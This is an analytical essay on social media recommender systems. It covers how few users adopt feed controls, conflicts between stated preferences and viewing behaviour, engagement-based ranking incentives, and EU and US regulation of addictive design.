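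Few people have used such controls in the past. Most platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said that only a few per cent of their users, at most, did anything to control their ranking beyond following accounts. The clearest figures come from Project Daisy, Meta's plan to let people hide the number of likes on posts. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) explains that Meta launched the option in May 2021 but left it off by default. An internal document from that year, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, gives these results:

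| Default setting | People whose like counts were hidden |
|---|---|
| Counts shown, and people can hide them | 0.72% |
| Counts hidden, and people can show them | 35% |

The default made a 49-fold difference. But when Meta hid the counts, 65 per cent of people turned them back on, so most people will change a setting if they notice it and dislike the result. If the two groups were similar, about a third of people would have accepted either default, so their setting isn't good evidence of what they prefer.

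Low uptake limits how much good a control can do overall. If 0.72 per cent of users adopt one and it improves their experience by half a standard deviation, the average across all users rises by only 0.0036 standard deviations. The people who use it might still be very glad of it, which is a good reason to offer it.

Letting people write requests in plain language could lead more of them to use feed controls, because "fewer disaster videos" is easier to write than to find in a menu. But participants in a 2024 workshop doubted that people who ignored simple buttons would write whole sentences. Prompting people to use the controls may help more. One platform had increased participation in its controls by as much as ten times with measures such as prompting, and the difference in refinements between the two versions of the YouTube tool also suggests that prompting helps.

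### When behaviour contradicts an instruction

Suppose Nora tells a platform in writing that she wants fewer videos of car-park arguments, then watches three the following week. Trattner asks what the platform should do in such a case. Meta combines users' written instructions with its existing signals, so a user's later viewing could gradually cancel out a request without the user knowing.

For example, Nora's app might give arguments 5 points and her sister's clips 4. Her instruction takes 2 points off arguments, which puts them below the clips at 3. But each argument she watches raises the predicted score for the next by 0.4. After she watches three, arguments score 4.2 and rank first again, even though the app still subtracts the 2 points.

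Nora's viewing might mean that she has changed her mind, or that she has had the kind of lapse she wrote the instruction to prevent. It might also partly reflect where the app put the videos. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people would choose it by about 40 per cent, but didn't significantly change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought it was. If the app keeps putting arguments at the top, some of the views it counts against her instruction will result from its own ranking.

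Trattner proposes that an explicit removal or pause should last as long as the platform told the user it would, unless the user deliberately changes it. Platforms could still adjust how they apply a softer request to "show less" based on what the user does. He also proposes that platforms tell users what will replace the removed posts and test whether an excluded topic comes back early.

This is a sensible rule because it doesn't require the platform to decide whether Nora's instruction or her viewing reflects what she really wants. If she has changed her mind, she can say so. The main objection is that people forget their settings. Someone who blocked news about an illness during a frightening fortnight might miss something useful a year later. The three-day limit on Threads avoids this, but anyone with a lasting wish has to keep repeating it. An occasional reminder, like those in the YouTube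 tool, would probably work better than letting settings expire or leaving them in place without one. The app could tell Nora that she had asked for fewer arguments but watched three, and ask whether she still wanted the limit. If she doesn't answer, the limit should stay, so that she can't cancel it just by ignoring a notification.

### Are any of these systems thick?

None of these systems meets all three of the requirements that Edelman and colleagues set for a thick model.

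| System | Separates values from other signals? | Represents shared values? | Can users trace a decision to something they endorsed? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders for 19 values | Partly, because it uses a fixed list of values | No | Yes, to a weight | Weighted score |
| Library of 78 values | Poorly, since "spam, reposts, bots" is on the list | Only as individual settings | Yes, to a weight | Weighted score |
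| Feed interview | No, it mixes purposes with topics and tone | No | Yes, to a description | Values-as-text |
| In-feed reflections | No, any topic can be a preference | No | Partly, because YouTube still ranks most of the feed | Values-as-text |
| Facebook's text controls | No | No | Only partly, since other signals also count | Values-as-text, used as one signal |

The psychological theory behind the sliders arranges values in a circle, with those that tend to conflict on opposite sides. People's settings loosely followed this pattern, but the ranking formula doesn't use it. If a user sets both tradition and independent thought to 1, the system simply adds the points. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that independent sliders hide some of these conflicts, and that the formula can't represent a wish that applies only in some situations, such as wanting more caring in political posts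 but not elsewhere.

The feed interview comes closest to a thick model, because it starts with the question of what the feed is for. It did better than an unaided description, which is some evidence that drawing out people's wishes improves a feed. But the interview added detail of every kind, so the result doesn't show that separating values from tastes would improve the feed further. To test that, researchers would need to give the same people one feed based on a values card and another based on an equally detailed description.

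Recording why a user gave an instruction could help most when their behaviour conflicts with it. If Nora had explained that she wanted to see fewer arguments because they left her irritable, the app could treat a good-humoured debate between two cooks differently from another row in a car park. It would not count watching the debate as going against her instruction.

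## Why do platforms still rank by engagement, and what could change that?

Facebook now lets people describe the feed they want, but it still combines their requests with predictions of what they will click on and watch. There are three main explanations for why platforms still rank by engagement. They earn more when people watch or buy more, they find anything better hard to measure, and their internal routines favour changes whose effects show up quickly in tests. All three may be true, but they call for different remedies. Better surveys won't achieve much if a company profits from ignoring them, and a new law won't solve the problem of measuring how much a user valued the time they spent.

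### Revenue and other aims

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief on EU consumer law, that addictive design is a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. *Addictive online design* (2026), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also discusses the business model as an incentive for such design, along with the psychology behind it and the evidence on policies to limit it.

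Suppose an app shows Nora an advert every five minutes and earns 1p for each, so it earns 8p from her forty minutes. If the app stopped after her sister's clips, she would leave after twenty minutes and it would earn 4p. She might prefer the shorter evening, but the app would lose money unless she came back more often or advertisers paid more to reach her.

A company may want more from its users than watching adverts. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) starts from an "independent-advice benchmark", roughly what a disinterested adviser would recommend, and lists fifteen other aims that can pull a platform's recommendations away from it.

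| Group | Aims, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Value now | Earning from other firms' sales, selling its own products, capturing more of what users would pay, selling recommendations, creating space for adverts, learning users' preferences |
| Value later | Engagement and retention, shaping how users see the options, steering demand for operational reasons, making users depend on its other services, protecting its position as a gateway |
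| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuading users for third parties, ideological and social influence, welfare and the public interest, safety and integrity |

Only a few of these aims are directly about what is good for users or the public. The list doesn't show how much weight any company gives to each, and several aims can favour the same item. Franck and Peitz point out that users often can't tell whether a product comes first because it is relevant, because somebody paid, or because the platform sells it.

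The mix of aims depends on how a company earns its money. A shop that takes a percentage of each sale has a reason to recommend expensive products. Suppose shoppers have a 5 per cent chance of buying a £60 coat and a 4 per cent chance of buying a £100 one. With a 10 per cent commission, the platform earns an average of 30p each time it recommends the cheaper coat and 40p each time it recommends the more expensive one. With a flat fee of £6 per sale, it would earn 30p and 24p, so it would do better to recommend the cheaper coat, which shoppers are more likely to buy.

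*Recommendation Design, Pricing, and Regulation* (Marstaller, 2026) examines this kind of incentive in a theoretical model. If a government caps the commission rate, the platform may give low prices less weight in its ranking, which reduces the benefit to shoppers. Capping a flat fee can work better, because the platform then cares more about the number of sales than their value. Under either cap, the shop earns more from a buyer who is still glad of a coat a year later only through fewer returns and repeat custom.

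Advertising revenue can't explain why Netflix used viewing hours to judge new algorithms. When Gomez-Uribe and Hunt described its methods in 2015, Netflix relied on subscriptions, so it earned nothing extra from another hour of viewing and its interests should have been closer to the viewer's. It used hours because they responded sooner than retention. That choice may also do harm. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) reports on an economic model by Samsun Knight in which repeated exposure changes people's tastes. In this model, a service can predict each choice very accurately and still become less satisfying over time.

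Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking by engagement increases retention, but that adding quality scores and survey answers can increase retention further. If they are right, some platforms could make more money by relying less on engagement, so revenue alone can't explain why they haven't done so.

### Why better measures are hard to use

One obstacle is that nobody knows how much weight a better signal should get. A platform could test different scoring formulas to see which brings people back, but ten weights with three possible values each already give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 formulas. Each would need a long test on a large group of users. Cunningham and colleagues say that platforms can therefore try only a small subset.

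Past records are easier to use but can mislead. For example, people who write long comments may return more often because they were already devoted to the service. In that case, showing everyone posts that attract long comments wouldn't make other people return more often.

Records can also mislead a company about whether quality and engagement conflict, since it mostly sees how people respond to posts its ranking has already chosen. For example, a company might have four posts, one for each combination of 0 or 10 for quality and 0 or 10 for predicted engagement. The two scores are unrelated. But if the feed shows only posts with a total of at least 10, it leaves out the post that scores 0 on both. Among the remaining three, the correlation is −0.5, and the company might wrongly conclude that better posts are generally less engaging. Staff at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues organised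 nevertheless thought there was enough other evidence that the conflict was real.

These difficulties are serious, but platforms have partly overcome them. YouTube and Kuaishou use predicted survey answers in their rankings even though few people answer the surveys. Measurement problems explain why such signals are weak and expensive, but they are a poorer explanation for why a company would not use them at all.

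### Four things a company can maximise

Critics often say that platforms "maximise engagement", which can refer to any of the four levels of objective that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish.

| Level | Typical measures | Usual period |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Daily active users, revenue, how often people see posts that break the rules | No fixed period |
| Team goal | Changes in posts seen, daily active users and quality, compared with a holdout group | 6 to 12 months |
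| Launch test | Changes in clicks, posts seen and quality | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Scoring formula | Predicted clicks and predicted quality for each item | The moment of ranking |

A company whose leaders sincerely aim for long-term retention can still approve changes that reduce it, because it decides on each launch long before the effect on retention is visible. Suppose a change raises clicks by 1 per cent within days but lowers the share of users still active after six months by 0.1 percentage points. Netflix estimates that detecting a loss of that size takes about two million people in each group, and a two-week test would end before most of the loss had happened. The team would see more clicks and no sign of harm, so it would launch the change.

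If the company launched twenty such changes, the combined loss could reach 2 percentage points. The sample needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so about 5,000 people in each group would be enough to detect a loss that large. A long-running holdout group would reveal the loss, but wouldn't show which of the twenty changes caused it. The delayed reversals at YouTube and Facebook suggest real companies face this problem.

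However, short tests can also understate how much engagement ranking increases use, because they miss slow effects. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent had fallen by 3 per cent after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 experiment, time spent was 20 per cent lower on average over three months. The two tests differed in other ways, but a ten-day test may well miss most of the increase in use from engagement ranking.

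Routines are probably the easiest of the three causes for a company to fix on its own. It could run important tests for longer, keep holdout groups for years and check whether its short-term signals still predict the long-term ones. This wouldn't require a new theory of value, but it would delay launches and leave some users without improvements.

How far better measurement would help users depends on revenue. Suppose a company could perfectly measure how much each session benefited the user. A subscription service would have a commercial reason to use that measure wherever benefit predicted renewals, and an advertising-funded app would use it wherever better sessions brought people back. Neither would have much reason to use it for people who return out of habit, or who stay on Instagram only because their friends do. Measurement problems and routine help explain why companies pursue retention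 so clumsily, but companies would probably still pursue it if they had a better measure of benefit, because retention brings in revenue.

### From connection to quarterly revenue

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues trace a similar loss of information through a stack of institutions. Nora's wish to stay close to her sister becomes forty minutes of engagement, then one more daily active user, then a tiny addition to quarterly revenue. An investor who wanted to reward the company for bringing the sisters closer couldn't, because the accounts don't include closeness.

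This explains why a repair at one level may not last. An engineer might add predicted survey answers to the scoring formula, but the team might drop them after a two-week test that counts clicks. Even if they passed that test, the company might remove them after a quarter of disappointing revenue. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to change AI systems and the institutions around them together, using thick models that preserve more of what people care about from one level to the next.

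They give two more reasons why the mismatch persists. First, people may find it hard to express a goal they share. In their example, political pressure makes standardised test scores the focus of education policy, so parents and voters argue about raising scores and never discuss whether schools produce creative or well-rounded citizens. Second, democratic correction takes years or decades, while technology changes much faster.

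Edelman and colleagues admit that real institutions don't form such a neat hierarchy. Journalists, regulators and angry parents can tell investors things that the accounts leave out. A more important difficulty is that investors' interests can conflict with users' even when no information is lost. An investor who understood Nora's evening perfectly might still prefer the version that earned 8p to the one that earned 4p. With a thick model, the investor could see what Nora would lose, but somebody would still have to change which version earned more.

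### What the law asks for

Most legal measures that deal directly with feeds leave the design alone and let users avoid it, rather than making some designs more expensive for companies.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the default ranking |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 | In force | None, because they require explanations and an alternative |
| EU Digital Services Act, duties to reduce risks | In force, with two preliminary findings against TikTok this year | May limit it |
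| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposed | None, because it mainly provides an off switch |
| Australian opt-out from algorithmic feeds | Proposed | None for people who don't opt out |
| US lawsuits over platform design | In the courts | Could make some designs more expensive |

Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, users must be able to reach that choice directly. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Trattner notes that neither article gives people a general right to reset their feed. The Commission's 2025 guidelines recommend complete and permanent resets for minors, but following the guidelines is voluntary.

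An option without profiling can still rank by engagement. A list of the country's most-clicked videos, for example, would rank entirely by clicks without using a profile of Nora. Few people may choose the alternative anyway, just as few hid like counts when Meta made that optional. The proposed Australian off switch would have the same weakness, and Trattner points to earlier arguments that an on-off switch is not enough.

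#### The cases against TikTok

The Digital Services Act can affect the default feed through its duties to assess and reduce risks. In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the Act, partly because its endless scroll could push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok could be fined up to 6 per cent of the global turnover of its parent company, ByteDance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum would be about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

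In November the European Commission announced a second preliminary finding, this time against TikTok's recommender itself (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The finding concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed repeatedly shows someone the same kind of harmful material. Loupia (2026), in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*, gives the example of a person who presses "not interested" under a video about losing weight and may still get more videos on the subject. This is a clear case of a platform setting aside a stated preference, which a regulator is treating as a possible breach of the law.

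Dittmer (2026) reports in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the Commission accuses TikTok of failing to adequately assess and reduce the risk, especially for young people and vulnerable adults. TikTok might satisfy the Commission by limiting how many videos about dieting or depression it shows in a row, while ranking everything else by predicted watch time. That could prevent serious harm, but it would restrict the pursuit of engagement rather than replace it. Dittmer wants binding rules on design, partly because several platforms share the features at issue.

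#### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, as its *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) confirms. It is not yet law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions, and the Act would apply twelve months after it entered into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for some widespread breaches.

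Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, both recent European Commission proposals, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the act would let users switch off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would encourage it. Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks, which reward people for using a service every day.

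Consumer law has mostly dealt with whether companies mislead people into buying things. The proposal would also explicitly count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A company could therefore treat Nora unfairly by manipulating her into watching for longer, even if she bought nothing. In effect, the law would recognise that watch time may reflect manipulation rather than preference.

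Yet the remedy is mostly an option to turn addictive design features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, says in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone. It rejected the idea partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Among people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent wanted the features to stay off unless users turned them on. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports 78 per cent support for disabling them automatically on minors' accounts. People who answer consultations usually care more about the subject than most, so these figures may overstate public support.

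Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, which annoyed people so much that companies could use the annoyance as an argument against privacy law. The Commission's concern about users is still reasonable, since many people like autoplay. If autoplay were off by default, they could turn it on with a tap, but people who don't mind either way would watch less, so this would cost platforms more.

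Article 10 of the Act would also ban interfaces that manipulate people or materially distort their economic behaviour. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether such provisions would make some addictive features illegal even if users could turn them off. If courts ruled that they did, companies would have to change the default design, but the proposal doesn't specify what they should rank by instead.

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Regulators face the same measurement problem as platforms, because valuing lost time requires deciding which time people lost and which they enjoyed.

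#### Competition law and the American courts

The EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits the largest "gatekeeper" platforms from favouring their own products in rankings, among other things. This restricts one of the fifteen aims on Franck and Peitz's list but has little bearing on how long Nora watches. Franck and Peitz conclude that the Act protects certain choices and access rights but does not regulate a platform's power over recommendations as such.

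In the United States, much of the pressure has come from lawsuits. In 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep young people using them compulsively. Large enough damages awards could make a compulsive design unprofitable and so change the company's goal, although they wouldn't tell it how to order a feed. Lawsuits are better suited to serious harm than to wasted time. A court might compensate a teenager whose feed made an eating disorder worse, but Nora would be very unlikely to have a claim for spending twenty irritating minutes on car-park arguments.

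### Paying suppliers for the benefit users report

A more radical idea is to change what suppliers get paid for. Edelman and colleagues give AI "market intermediaries" that promote meaning as one example of thick models. In one version, an intermediary collects money from users and pays suppliers according to how much the users judge they have benefited.

For example, Nora might pay an intermediary £10 a month and use three services. At the end of the month, she divides ten points among them according to how much good each did her.

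| Service | Minutes used | Payment by minutes | Nora's points | Payment by points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos of arguments | 300 | £6.00 | 1 | £1.00 |
| Clips shared with her sister | 120 | £2.40 | 6 | £6.00 |
| Cookery lessons | 80 | £1.60 | 3 | £3.00 |

If Nora divided her own money among suppliers, the supplier of the arguments would no longer gain from keeping her watching. This would change the revenue at the top of the stack, which the European off switches do not affect. It would also avoid one difficulty with thick measures, because nobody would have to compare her closeness to her sister with another person's enjoyment of opera. But people who paid more would have more influence over what suppliers made, and many users would have to start paying for services that now cost them no money.

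The main problem is measuring benefit well enough to base payments on it. Nora could divide ten points among three services once a month, but not among the hundreds of people whose videos appear in her feed. If the intermediary asked about single videos instead, it would get very few answers. Suppose answers on a five-point scale typically vary by about one point. Estimating a supplier's average to within about 0.2 points then takes around 100 answers. At Kuaishou's response rate, that would require more than a million views, which a popular channel could get in a day but a small one might never get.

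Paying suppliers based on users' answers would also give them a reason to influence those answers. They could plead for points at the end of each video, offer gifts, or make people feel they had learned more than they had. Surveying a random sample of users would make bribery harder, and asking again six months later would give people time to notice whether cookery lessons had improved their cooking. But suppliers need money sooner than that, and people may not remember which video taught them what.

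Even if Nora answers honestly, she may credit the wrong supplier. She would give six points to the app that carries her sister's clips, although most of the benefit comes from her sister, and they might have talked on the phone without the app. To find out what the app contributed, the intermediary would have to compare Nora with similar people who went without it and ask both groups how close they felt to their families.
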